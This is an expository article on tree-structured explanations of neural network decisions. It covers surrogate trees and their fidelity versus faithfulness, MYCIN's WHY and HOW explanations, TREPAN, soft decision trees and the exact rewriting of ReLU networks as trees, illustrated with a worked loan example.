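# Tree-structured and hierarchical explanations of neural network decisions

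## What a tree-structured explanation is

A tree-structured explanation presents a neural network's decision to a person as branches or levels. Some are decision trees, which start with a question at the root and branch with each answer until they reach a leaf that gives the decision. Others group the words of a sentence, or the regions of an image, by how much they counted towards the result. A newer type turns the long written reasoning of a language model (the kind of network behind chatbots) into an outline with headings and subheadings. The idea dates back to at least 1995, when Craven and Shavlik grew decision trees from networks in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They argued that people cannot be confident in a system unless they understand how it arrives at its decisions.

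A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. A hypothetical network for judging loan applications might take as inputs an applicant's income, savings, missed payments, postcode and a few dozen other facts, each coded as a number. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function f, giving f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on until the last layer produces a score. If the score is above some threshold, the answer is "approve". Training sets the weights by adjusting them until the answers on past cases are mostly right.

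Anyone with access to the network can look up these numbers, but they do little to explain its decision. Suppose unit 14 in a middle layer outputs 0.83 for some applicant. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, explain why that doesn't read as a reason. One can work out what activates a unit near the input, or how a unit near the output affects the answer. But in a middle layer, both the causes and the effects of a unit's output run through other units, and its effect depends on what the rest of the layer is doing, so 0.83 means nothing by itself. A network can also reach reliable answers by adding up a very large number of weak regularities, some of them accidents of the training data, and the weights don't show which ones are accidental. Larger networks are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*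 (2025) describes models with billions of weights as a "dense web of connections" that people cannot easily decipher.

### The loan tree

A decision tree for the same job would fit on a card. This one has seven nodes, three of them questions and four of them leaves:

- Is yearly income at least £40,000?
  - If no: are savings at least £10,000?
    - If yes: approve
    - If no: refuse
  - If yes: has the applicant missed more than two payments in the past two years?
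    - If yes: refuse
    - If no: approve

A surrogate tree is a decision tree that an algorithm fits to a network's outputs so that people can read the tree instead of the network.

For example, an applicant named Ana earns £52,000, has £4,000 in savings and has missed three payments. Her path through the tree has two conditions, an income of at least £40,000 and more than two missed payments in the past two years, and it ends in the answer "no". The path doesn't include the question about savings. *ReasonX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) defines a path as a conjunction of conditions, all of which must hold, and treats the resulting rule as the explanation of the tree's answer for that case.

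A path can include facts that weren't needed for the answer. Ana's savings are so low that, given her missed payments, the tree would have turned her down at any income. State and colleagues describe a stricter notion, the sufficient reason, which is a smallest set of facts about a case that fixes the answer whatever the other facts are. Ana has two sufficient reasons, her income together with her missed payments and her savings together with her missed payments. The path gives only the first, because the income question is at the root. So even when the whole tree is visible, a path is only one of several accounts of the answer. It shows how the tree reached its answer but may not tell Ana why she was turned down.

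### A rule, an input or a piece of writing

The loan tree arranges a decision rule. Its branches are answers to questions, and one tree covers every applicant. The claim that it carries about the network is modest and easy to check: put an applicant through both, and the two answers will usually match. Nothing follows about the inside of the network. Frosst and Hinton are frank about this with their own tree, which mimics the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way". A surrogate can also be local, fitted only to applicants much like Ana, and then the claim shrinks to that neighbourhood. (Some networks have a tree built into them as a working part. There the path is part of the computation itself, which makes for a much stronger claim.)

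A hierarchy of input parts explains a network's prediction for a single input. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, use the example of the phrase "not very good", which a network has classed as negative. Each node is a group of words, with a score for how far and in which direction the group pushed the prediction. The single words are at the bottom. One level up, "very" and "good" form a strongly positive group, which becomes negative when "not" is added. The nodes contain no questions, and the hierarchy gives no rule for classifying other sentences. A flat list of word scores would miss the change from positive to negative, since "good" alone counts towards a positive classification. For Ana, such a hierarchy might show that her missed payments have little influence alone but a great deal when combined with her income.

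The last kind arranges text. Many language models now write out their working before they answer, and this reasoning trace can run to thousands of words. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to sort the lines of a trace into phases, such as defining the problem or checking a first answer, and then into subphases, such as trying an alternative. Each level has a short summary, and the original lines are at the bottom. Such an outline is accurate if the model wrote these things in this order and the labels describe them fairly.

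That is a claim about a document, and Felder and colleagues take no position on whether a trace matches the underlying mechanical process. To treat the document as an explanation of the decision, a reader needs to know that the model reached its answer through the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as information flowing from the prompt to the written reasoning and from there to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, information takes a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer, and the written reasoning may look sensible without having contributed to it. Reading the trace more closely only partly solves this problem. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues measure a step's importance by how much including it changes the model's chance of reaching its final answer, and they conclude that a step's wording only partly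 reveals its importance. An outline can therefore mislead if its summaries misdescribe the trace or if the trace itself misdescribes the computation.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is the share of cases on which a surrogate gives the same answer as the model it imitates. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, write it as 1 − L(E, B), where L is the penalty for disagreement between the explanation E and the black box B, averaged over the cases one expects to meet. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they match.

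Fidelity is also different from accuracy, and Craven and Shavlik measure the two separately. If the network rejects Ana's loan application but she would have repaid the loan, the network made a mistake. A tree that also rejects her gains fidelity but loses accuracy. A surrogate should make the same mistake, because its purpose is to copy the network.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The loan tree is very plausible. Lenders do care about missed payments, so few people would object if a bank gave Ana this reason.

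Suppose, though, that the network makes no use of missed payments at all. For applicants who earn £40,000 or more, its answer turns on the postcode, and people in certain postcodes happen to have missed more payments. A hundred applicants might then fall out like this:

| Applicants | Number | Network | Loan tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under £40,000 | 40 | depends on savings | same answer for all 40 |
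| Higher income, listed postcode, more than two missed payments | 18 | refuse | refuse |
| Higher income, listed postcode, two or fewer | 2 | refuse | approve |
| Higher income, other postcode, more than two missed payments | 3 | approve | refuse |
| Higher income, other postcode, two or fewer | 37 | approve | approve |

The tree and the network agree on 95 of the 100. Ana is one of the 18. Both turn her down, but the tree's reason is false. If she pays every bill on time for two years, the tree's answer changes to "approve" and the network's does not. If she moves house tomorrow, only the network's answer changes to "approve".

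All five disagreements involve applicants whose postcode and payment history don't match, a pattern that a single overall fidelity figure hides. State and colleagues define fidelity at a leaf as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same answer for cases that land there. The tree sends 21 applicants to Ana's leaf and the network refuses 18 of them, so fidelity there is about 86%, against 100% at the two savings leaves. The lower figure is only a hint that something is wrong on Ana's side of the tree. If postcodes and missed payments had matched exactly in these hundred people, fidelity would have been perfect at every leaf and the tree's reason would have been just as false. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead about which features the model relies on, because features correlate.

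*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a higher-stakes example. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again depend on age and criminal history, and do not use race explicitly. Race correlates with both, so a surrogate could match such a model closely using a rule about race that the model doesn't contain. Rudin prefers to call these surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, and that name fits the loan tree. A manager can quite safely use the tree to estimate roughly how many of next month's applications will fail, but Ana can't safely use it for her purposes.

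Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people treat fidelity as evidence of faithfulness because they assume, often without saying so, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The loan tree is a counterexample to this assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is futile to demand perfect faithfulness, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. They propose instead to judge how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs. By that standard, the loan tree does well for applicants on low incomes and badly for everyone else.

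### How to tell whether someone has understood

All of that concerns the explanation. Whether a person has understood anything is a further question, and researchers put it in four main ways.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They distinguish two tests of this. In forward simulation, the person sees a new case and predicts the model's answer. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case and the model's answer, then predicts how the model would answer if the case were changed in some way. The difference matters for surrogates. Someone who had memorised the loan tree, and knew nothing else about the network, would score about 95% on ordinary new applicants but would wrongly predict what happens if Ana clears her record.

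Finding errors is a different skill from simulation. The person sees a case and the network's output and decides whether the output is right, which takes some knowledge of lending as well as of the network. *Why not both?* (2023) therefore scores the two skills separately. People can fail to find errors through over-trust, which means following the AI when it is wrong. But even if an explanation helps people catch errors, it may not be true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs that came with highlighted punctuation, and would catch more errors, even though every explanation they saw was false.

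A researcher can also ask people to summarize the model in their own words. Felder and colleagues have people describe the model's main strategy, and two graders who do not know which display each person used mark the answers as insufficient, partial or complete. A good mark shows that the person understood the display, but not that the display was true of the network. A flawless summary of the loan tree, for example, would still mention missed payments. Good summaries and good predictions also don't always go together. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some people predicted an AI's answers well but named the wrong rule.

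The easiest method is self-rating, in which people score an explanation or their own grasp of it on a scale. Hase and Bansal, for example, ask, "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The person answering has seen the explanation but not the network's workings, so the rating measures plausibility. Ana would probably give the loan tree a high mark because it is short and sensible and matches the answer she got, but none of that bears on whether it is true. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who could judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

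People also misjudge their own understanding. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) links self-ratings to the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of laypeople to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Their ratings drop when they are asked to use that understanding. Ratings are still useful, because people won't read a display they find baffling or tiresome, however faithful it is. But as a measure of understanding, ratings should be paired with one of the other tests. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people's ratings predicted whether they would correctly anticipate the model's behaviour, and Baer and colleagues found only a weak link, which nearly disappeared when the explanations were partly wrong.

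## Whether a tree answers "why" or "how"

Well before anyone grew trees from neural networks, researchers ran into the difference between how a program reached an answer and why the answer is sound. This happened with MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. MYCIN used if-then rules supplied by medical experts, not a neural network. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conclusion follows when the conditions definitely hold. One rule gives evidence of strength 0.8 that an organism is *Neisseria* if it is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test).

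MYCIN ran these rules backwards. It started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and looked for rules with a conclusion about it. The conditions of those rules became goals in their turn, and where it had no rules for a goal, it put a question to the doctor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter based on a 1977 paper, describe the record that the program kept as it went, which they call the history tree. Part of one looks like this:

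- Goal: identify organism 1
  - Rule 009 (failed)
    - Goal: find its gram stain (question 11 to the doctor)
  - Rule 003 (succeeded)
    - Goal: find its category
      - Rule 037 (succeeded)
        - Goal: find out whether the patient caught the infection in hospital (question 15 to the doctor)

Each branch of this tree is a way to achieve a goal, unlike in a decision tree such as the loan tree, where each branch is an answer to a question.

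The doctor could use the record during the consultation. Suppose she reaches question 15, wonders why a question about hospitals is relevant, and types WHY. MYCIN prints the goal one level up, which is to find the organism's category, and then Rule 037. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, which satisfies three of the rule's conditions. If the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. If she types WHY again, MYCIN goes up another level and shows that Rule 003 uses the category to identify the organism.

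The HOW command moves down the tree instead. The doctor types HOW and the number of any fact on the screen, and MYCIN shows where that fact came from. For the organism's use of oxygen, it cites Rule 027, which assigned 0.8 to growing with or without oxygen and 0.2 to growing only without it. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and refers her to question 11.

Climbing the tree therefore ends at the user's original goal, and descending ends at what the user typed in. *Knowledge-Level Explanation*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes the same two commands in a program that diagnoses house wiring. If the user keeps typing "why", the program eventually answers "Because that is what you asked me!"

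Both commands return rules, partly because of how WHY began. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the MYCIN project, it started as a debugging command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then had the program translate the rules into English, and Randall Davis changed RULE to WHY and added HOW and the history tree, but a doctor who typed WHY still got a rule.

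### What the rules left out

A trace explanation gives the steps or rules that led to a decision, while a justification explains why those steps or rules are sound. MYCIN could give a trace but not a justification, as Davis acknowledges in *Explanation* (1980), his chapter on these commands. His example is a rule that a gram-negative rod from a hospital infection may be *Pseudomonas*, with a strength of 0.2. A newcomer might ask why that is true. The answer is that some bacteria are very common in hospitals, but MYCIN contained no such knowledge. Davis accepts that such questions could go on forever and that a program has to stop somewhere, but he objects that MYCIN couldn't answer even one of them. It also couldn't explain why it asked one question instead of another, or why it asked at that point, though both are ordinary meanings of "why".

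MYCIN's explanations left out the reason that a student would want, even though they were far more faithful than the loan tree's account of the network. Davis had put accuracy ahead of every other aim, without embellishing the program's behaviour, so the rules on the screen were the rules that had run. The choice of drugs was a partial exception, since much of that process was ordinary code that WHY and HOW couldn't explain.

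William Clancey's tutoring program GUIDON was meant to teach MYCIN's rules to medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) reports his surprise at how little the explanation commands helped students. He uses a rule about steroids to sort the knowledge missing from the explanations into three kinds. Under this rule, if a patient has bacterial meningitis, the only evidence is circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* (0.1).

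Support knowledge is the reason the rule is true. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. Structural knowledge places the rule's terms in wider categories: taking steroids is one of several ways to have weakened defences, and the three bacteria are all gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of meningitis. Strategic knowledge is the plan behind asking about steroids at this point, which is to look early for anything that widens the list of possible causes. MYCIN had only the rule, whereas a doctor who knows all this can explain the rule, remember it and see where it belongs in a diagnosis.

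Knowing the reason for a rule matters most when the rule should be broken. Clancey discusses the rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a later version of the same work. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell when to break it, but the reason shows that an exception is justified when the infection might kill the child, because stained teeth are the lesser harm.

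The order of MYCIN's questions raised a different problem. Within a rule, the order of the conditions often had a purpose. The steroids rule put "the infection is meningitis" before "the meningitis is bacterial" because doctors go from the general to the specific, but the rule didn't record that reason. The order of the rules themselves often had no medical reason for a student to learn. MYCIN tried them in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when somebody had typed them in. It asked about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543.

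### Recording the reasons

Swartout (1981) points out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that a program can run well without the knowledge its programmer used to write it, just as you can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. He was working on a program that gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly too large a dose. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask whatever came to mind. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program couldn't explain, so Swartout told them that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

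His solution was a second program, XPLAIN, that writes the adviser and records its steps. XPLAIN starts with a model of causes and effects in the body and some general principles of treatment. One principle is to give less of the drug to a patient with any finding that can cause the same dangerous effect as the drug. XPLAIN searches the causal model for such findings, identifies low potassium and high calcium, and writes a check for each. The record of these steps is a tree, with "administer digitalis" at the top and increasingly specific tasks underneath.

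When the old program asked for a calcium level and a doctor typed "why", it answered only that it was checking sensitivity to calcium as a step towards starting therapy, moving up the tree as MYCIN does. When a doctor asks the new program why it needs a potassium level, it explains that low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over its rhythm, which can lead to a dangerous arrhythmia. It adds that digitalis has the same effect, so it lowers the dose.

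This is a real justification, and it comes from a tree. Clancey also describes support knowledge as a tree, in which finer-grained steps can justify each step of the reasoning. So a tree's branching shape doesn't prevent it from justifying reasoning. Swartout gets a better answer because his tree contains medical causes that somebody wrote down first. Even then, the justification goes no further than the causal model.

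### Four questions to one decision tree

Later work turned to questions that a decision tree can answer with no such help. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, compared several. (A context-aware system acts on what its sensors pick up, without waiting for an instruction.) Four of their questions work on any decision tree, including the one that turned down Ana:

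- **Why?** Return her path. She earns at least £40,000 and has missed more than two payments.
- **Why Not?** Find a path that ends in "approve" and list the conditions on it that she fails. On the nearest one, she fails only the condition about missed payments.
- **How To?** List every path that ends in "approve", whoever is asking. There are two.
- **What If?** Change one of her facts and run the tree again. With one missed payment instead of three, the answer is "approve".

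In two online experiments, a total of 211 participants saw examples of a system's behaviour with explanations, then took tests of how well they understood it. Why and Why Not answers were the most effective. How To and What If answers did little to improve participants' understanding of the system or their trust in it.

All four answers come from the same tree, so having the information somewhere in the tree is evidently not enough for people to understand the system. I think this is because Why and Why Not are about the case on the screen, whereas What If leaves people to think of an informative change themselves, but the comparison doesn't establish this. The comparison also tests whether people understand what a system does, so a participant could get full marks without knowing whether the system's rules were good.

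The Why answer can include conditions that weren't needed, as Ana's does. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives an example with two inputs, which can be restated in terms of loans. A lender approves anyone with a guarantor or with £10,000 in savings, and the tree checks for the guarantor first. An applicant with savings and no guarantor follows the path "no guarantor, enough savings, approve". Read as a reason, this path suggests that the missing guarantor helped, but the savings alone were enough for approval.

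*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that such surplus conditions are common. They appear in trees from several learning algorithms, in trees printed in textbooks, and even in provably optimal trees. For some functions, the surplus can be arbitrarily larger than the reason itself. The paper's algorithms remove it in negligible time in practice.

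Izza and colleagues also define "why" and "why not" precisely. A "why" answer is a sufficient reason for the decision, and Ana has two (income with missed payments, or savings with missed payments). A "why not" answer is a set of facts that would have to change to allow a different decision, with no unnecessary facts included. Each kind determines the other, because a "why not" set has to include at least one fact from every "why" set. Otherwise, an unchanged "why" set would still guarantee the old decision.

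For Ana, that gives two "why not" answers: her missed payments, and her income and savings together. If she earned *less* than £40,000 and had £10,000 saved, the tree would approve her despite her three missed payments, because it checks payment history only for people on higher incomes. The second answer is correct about the loan tree but would be terrible advice. It also gives a good reason to doubt the rule, which Ana's own path would not have shown.

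### Which "why" is in the tree

By now the word has had at least four meanings. Someone who asks "why" may want the facts that the decision turned on, the contrast with another outcome, the goal that a question serves, or the justification of the rule. The two sorts of tree cover them differently:

| What the person wants | Decision tree | MYCIN's history tree |
|---|---|---|
| The facts the decision turned on | Yes, once the surplus conditions are gone | Yes, by repeated HOW |
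| The contrast with another outcome | Yes, by comparing paths | Yes, from the condition that stopped the other rule |
| The goal a question serves | Barely: every question serves the same goal | Yes, by repeated WHY |
| The justification of the rule | No | No |

A decision tree can therefore answer some "why" questions, and the usual summary, that it gives the "how" and not the "why", is too harsh. The tree shows in full what counted against Ana and what would have had to be different. This explanation is perfectly faithful to the tree's own decisions, though not necessarily to a network's. But the tree can't show whether three missed payments should be enough to reject an applicant who earns £52,000. That requires evidence about borrowers, which the lender has to get from somewhere else.

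Nobody wrote the splits in a tree learned from a network, so they are harder to justify than MYCIN's rules. The steroids rule at least had a reason, which was unrecorded but could be recovered. When Clancey rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge in a form that kept strategy separate, he needed many hours with the original rule authors to work out what they had meant. Nobody can give a similar account of the £40,000 in a surrogate tree, because an algorithm chose that figure to help the tree match the network's answers. That correctly answers "why £40,000?", but it has as little to do with lending as MYCIN's rule numbers had to do with medicine.

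Swartout's method doesn't work for neural networks either. It records the reasoning behind a design, but training a network involves no reasoning about income or missed payments to record. A log of training would show millions of small changes to the weights. Davis had already noticed this problem in programs that mainly do arithmetic. He remarks that replaying the calculations for a complex electrical circuit "would teach little physics".

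A lender could still offer a weaker justification. Some of MYCIN's rules rested on what Clancey calls empirical association, a correlation that nobody can yet explain. Similarly, a bank could check how many past borrowers with Ana's income and payment history failed to repay, and print the figure beside the leaf. That would reasonably justify the rule as a way of predicting defaults. But a doctor who knows that the tetracycline rule exists to prevent blackened teeth can judge when to set it aside, and a bank with only a correlation can't. If Ana missed her payments during a postal strike, the bank can't tell from the figure whether she belongs among those borrowers.

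Attaching a justification to a surrogate tree can also make a false account of the network more convincing, a risk that didn't arise with MYCIN. In the earlier example, an expert could soundly justify the tree's rule with excellent evidence that missed payments predict default, even if the network relies on postcodes.

People notice the gap, at least when asked. In a loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants called rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, while 12 said they were hard to understand and pointed to the absence of "reasoning" for the rules, much as Davis's newcomer would have done about *Pseudomonas*.

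In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The explanations were charts and suggested changes, not trees. Participants mostly read them correctly when they contained the answer to a question, but when the answer was missing, participants often made up a plausible one and believed it came from the explanation. Giving them more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, didn't reliably correct this.

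Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that told people when an explanation didn't cover their question, said why, and offered one that did. In an online study with 316 people, this made participants significantly better at recognising conclusions that the explanation couldn't support. Nobody seems to have tried this with a decision tree, but it would be easy to add a note under Ana's path that these are the conditions the tree applied, and that the tree contains no evidence for or against applying them.

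## Extracting a decision tree from a trained network

To extract a decision tree from a trained network, an algorithm has to choose the question at each branch. It usually does this by running cases through the network and recording its outputs. Craven and Shavlik did this in the 1990s with an algorithm called TREPAN, which the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still cites as an early example of the approach.

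### TREPAN

An ordinary tree-learning algorithm works from a fixed set of past cases. It finds the question that best separates the classes, divides the cases by their answers, and repeats this with each group. The cases soon run out. Four rounds of questions split 300 patients into sixteen groups of about nineteen, and a question chosen on nineteen patients owes a lot to luck. TREPAN avoids this problem because a trained network will label as many new cases as anyone cares to make up. Craven and Shavlik call the network an oracle. The algorithm goes like this:

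1. Run the network on its training cases and replace the true labels with the network's answers. Start with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf where another question could add most to the fidelity of the whole tree.
3. Gather at least 1,000 cases that reach this leaf, inventing some if there are too few real ones, and have the network label them.
4. Choose the question that best separates the network's answers, and split the leaf in two.
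5. Go back to step 2, until every leaf almost certainly holds only one answer or the tree has 15 questions.

Step 2 makes the growth "best-first", whereas most algorithms of the time finished one branch before starting the next. A leaf n scores reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach(n) is the share of all cases that arrive there. In the loan tree, Ana's leaf has the highest score of the four, 0.21 × 3/21 = 0.03, so the next question would go there.

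TREPAN invents a case by drawing each feature's value from that feature's own distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path. This breaks the correlations between features, which helps show which ones the network uses. If a lender's network relies on postcodes, invented applicants with random postcodes will reveal it, because their postcodes are no longer correlated with missed payments. But some invented cases could never occur, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the tree may use some of its tests to match the network's outputs on them.

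A TREPAN question can also take the form "at least m of these n conditions". For heart disease, one might be "at least two of chest pain, high cholesterol and age over 60". An ordinary tree needs five questions to express the same thing. TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time for as long as the split improves, each time either keeping m the same or raising it by one.

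Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets, using networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

| | Heart disease | Promoters (DNA) | Protein coding (DNA) | Votes in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
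| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Questions, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Questions, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Conditions, TREPAN | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |

The TREPAN trees are more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four datasets, though the difference for promoters isn't statistically significant. They are also smaller, especially on protein coding, where the TREPAN tree has ten questions and the C4.5 tree has 155. Counting questions overstates the difference somewhat, because the ten questions contain 36 conditions in total.

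The promoter tree agrees with the correct answer more often than it agrees with the network. Because there are only two possible answers, the figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of the test cases. These disagreements make the tree a more accurate classifier but a less faithful surrogate for the network.

Craven and Shavlik argue from these counts of questions and conditions that their trees are as comprehensible as C4.5's, but they didn't test the trees with human readers.

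### Soft decision trees

Questions about single features suit medical records better than images, where one pixel carries almost no information. Frosst and Hinton therefore gave each node of their 2017 tree a filter, which is a set of weights, one for every pixel. Like a single unit of a network, the node adds up the weighted pixels and a constant (the bias), then passes the total z through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The result, between 0 and 1, is the probability of taking the right-hand branch. An extra multiplier on z can make the decisions sharper. Each leaf has a probability distribution over the possible answers that is the same for every image.

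A toy tree of depth two sorts digits into 0, 3 and 8 using two numbers, the amount of ink in the centre of the image and the amount at its left edge. For one image, these numbers are 0.9 and 0.2.

- The root has weight 4 on the centre and bias −2. So z = 4 × 0.9 − 2 = 1.6, and the probability of going right ("ink in the centre") is 0.83.
- The node on the right has weight 6 on the left edge and bias −3. So z = 6 × 0.2 − 3 = −1.8, and the probability of going right again ("ink at the edge") is 0.14.
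- The node on the left has weight 5 on the left edge and bias −2. So z = −1, and the probability of going right is 0.27.

Multiplying along each path gives the probability of reaching each leaf:

| Leaf | Probability of reaching it | Its distribution over 0, 3, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A: centre clear, edge clear | 0.12 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 |
| B: centre clear, edge inked | 0.05 | 0.95, 0.01, 0.04 |
| C: centre inked, edge clear | 0.71 | 0.02, 0.93, 0.05 |
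| D: centre inked, edge inked | 0.12 | 0.03, 0.07, 0.90 |

Frosst and Hinton take the answer from the most probable leaf. Here, leaf C gives a 3 with 93% confidence, and the explanation is the two filters on the path to it. Averaging all four leaves, weighted by their probabilities, would lower the confidence to 75%. Averaging was slightly more accurate in their tests, but it uses every filter in the tree, so the explanation would have to include them all. They chose the shorter explanation, which doesn't show how probable the other paths were.

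Training starts with a tree of fixed size and adjusts all its weights and leaves together. The target for each image combines the true label with the network's output probabilities. For example, the target for an image of a 3 might be 1% for a 0, 89% for a 3 and 10% for an 8. Unlike the true label alone, this target also shows that the 3 looks a bit like an 8.

The loss is the cross-entropy between the target T and each leaf's distribution Q, weighted by the probability P of reaching the leaf:

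L = −Σ_leaves P(leaf) × Σ_k T_k log Q_k(leaf)

(The paper's printed equation takes another logarithm of this sum before applying the minus sign, which must be a slip, since the sum is negative.) For the toy image, the loss is 0.86. Leaf D contributes almost as much of it as leaf C, though D is far less probable, because D's distribution fits a 3 so poorly. Training would reduce the loss by sending images like this one to D less often and by raising the probability C gives to an 8.

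Trees trained on this loss alone tended to get stuck, with some nodes sending nearly everything down one side, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for imbalance. If α is the average share of a node's cases that go to the right branch, the penalty for that node is proportional to −(0.5 log α + 0.5 log(1 − α)). This expression equals 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 when 99% of cases go the same way. Balance makes less sense low in the tree, where a node might reasonably receive far more of one digit than another, so they halved the penalty at each deeper level.

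On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.21% of the test images correctly. A soft tree of depth eight reached at most 94.45% when trained on the true labels, and 96.76% when trained with the help of the network's answers. This closed about half the gap, but the distilled tree makes four times as many mistakes as the network. Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but the two accuracies imply that the distilled tree and the network agree on between 96.0% and 97.6% of the test images. The distilled tree did much worse on a task of recognising capital letters from numerical measurements, reaching 81.0% against 95.9% for the group of networks it was distilled from.

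### Reading a filter

In a smaller MNIST tree, of depth four, one node receives almost only 3s and 8s. Its filter, drawn as an image, highlights the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. This makes the node's function easy to see, and because the node only weighs pixels, the filter and its bias describe it completely.

Filters higher in the tree are harder to name. The root has to divide ten digits into two groups, and the pattern of pixels that does this best may have no everyday name. Such a filter can still be informative. In a tree for the board game Connect Four, the first filter separated games played at the edges from games played in the centre. But a filter shows only how a node weighs its inputs in general. To know why a particular 3 went left, a reader has to combine the weights with that image's pixels, and ink in several unrelated places can add up to the same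 total as a closing stroke. The filter also doesn't show that the network itself checks those two areas.

### Rewriting a network exactly as a tree

Many networks have an equivalent decision tree, which gives the same output on every possible input. The most common unit in such networks is the ReLU, which outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Fixing which units are on (positive) and which are off leaves only multiplication by constants and addition, so the output is a linear formula in the inputs. A tree can therefore test the units one at a time and have the right formula at each leaf.

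Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units, u = max(0, x − 1) and v = max(0, 3 − x), whose output is 2u − v. The equivalent tree is:

- Is x greater than 1?
  - If no: the output is x − 3
  - If yes: is x less than 3?
    - If yes: the output is 3x − 5
    - If no: the output is 2x − 2

Two units with two states each could give four leaves, but only three are possible here because no number is both at most 1 and at least 3. In a deeper network, the question for a second-layer unit depends on which first-layer units are on, so each branch has its own version of the question. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extends the construction to convolutional and recurrent networks, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that it works for every feedforward ReLU network. Units whose output follows a smooth curve instead of straight pieces would need infinitely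 many branches.

Each unit can double the number of leaves. As Aytekin points out, a first layer of 64 units already gives 2^64 branches, or about 18 billion billion. Many of them are impossible, like the fourth leaf above, and in a very small network, removing those is enough to make the tree quite readable. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x² and cut its tree from 16 leaves to five this way. The boundaries between the five formulas aren't symmetrical around zero, which shows that the network never learned that x² is the same for 2 and −2.

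Larger networks need more drastic pruning. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, build only the branches that the training cases follow, and add others if a new case needs them. By their extrapolation, converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take between 3 and 30 minutes, whereas an earlier exact method would take about 6 × 10^49 years. Their method would also need up to 630 gigabytes of memory. Most of the networks they explained had twelve hidden units.

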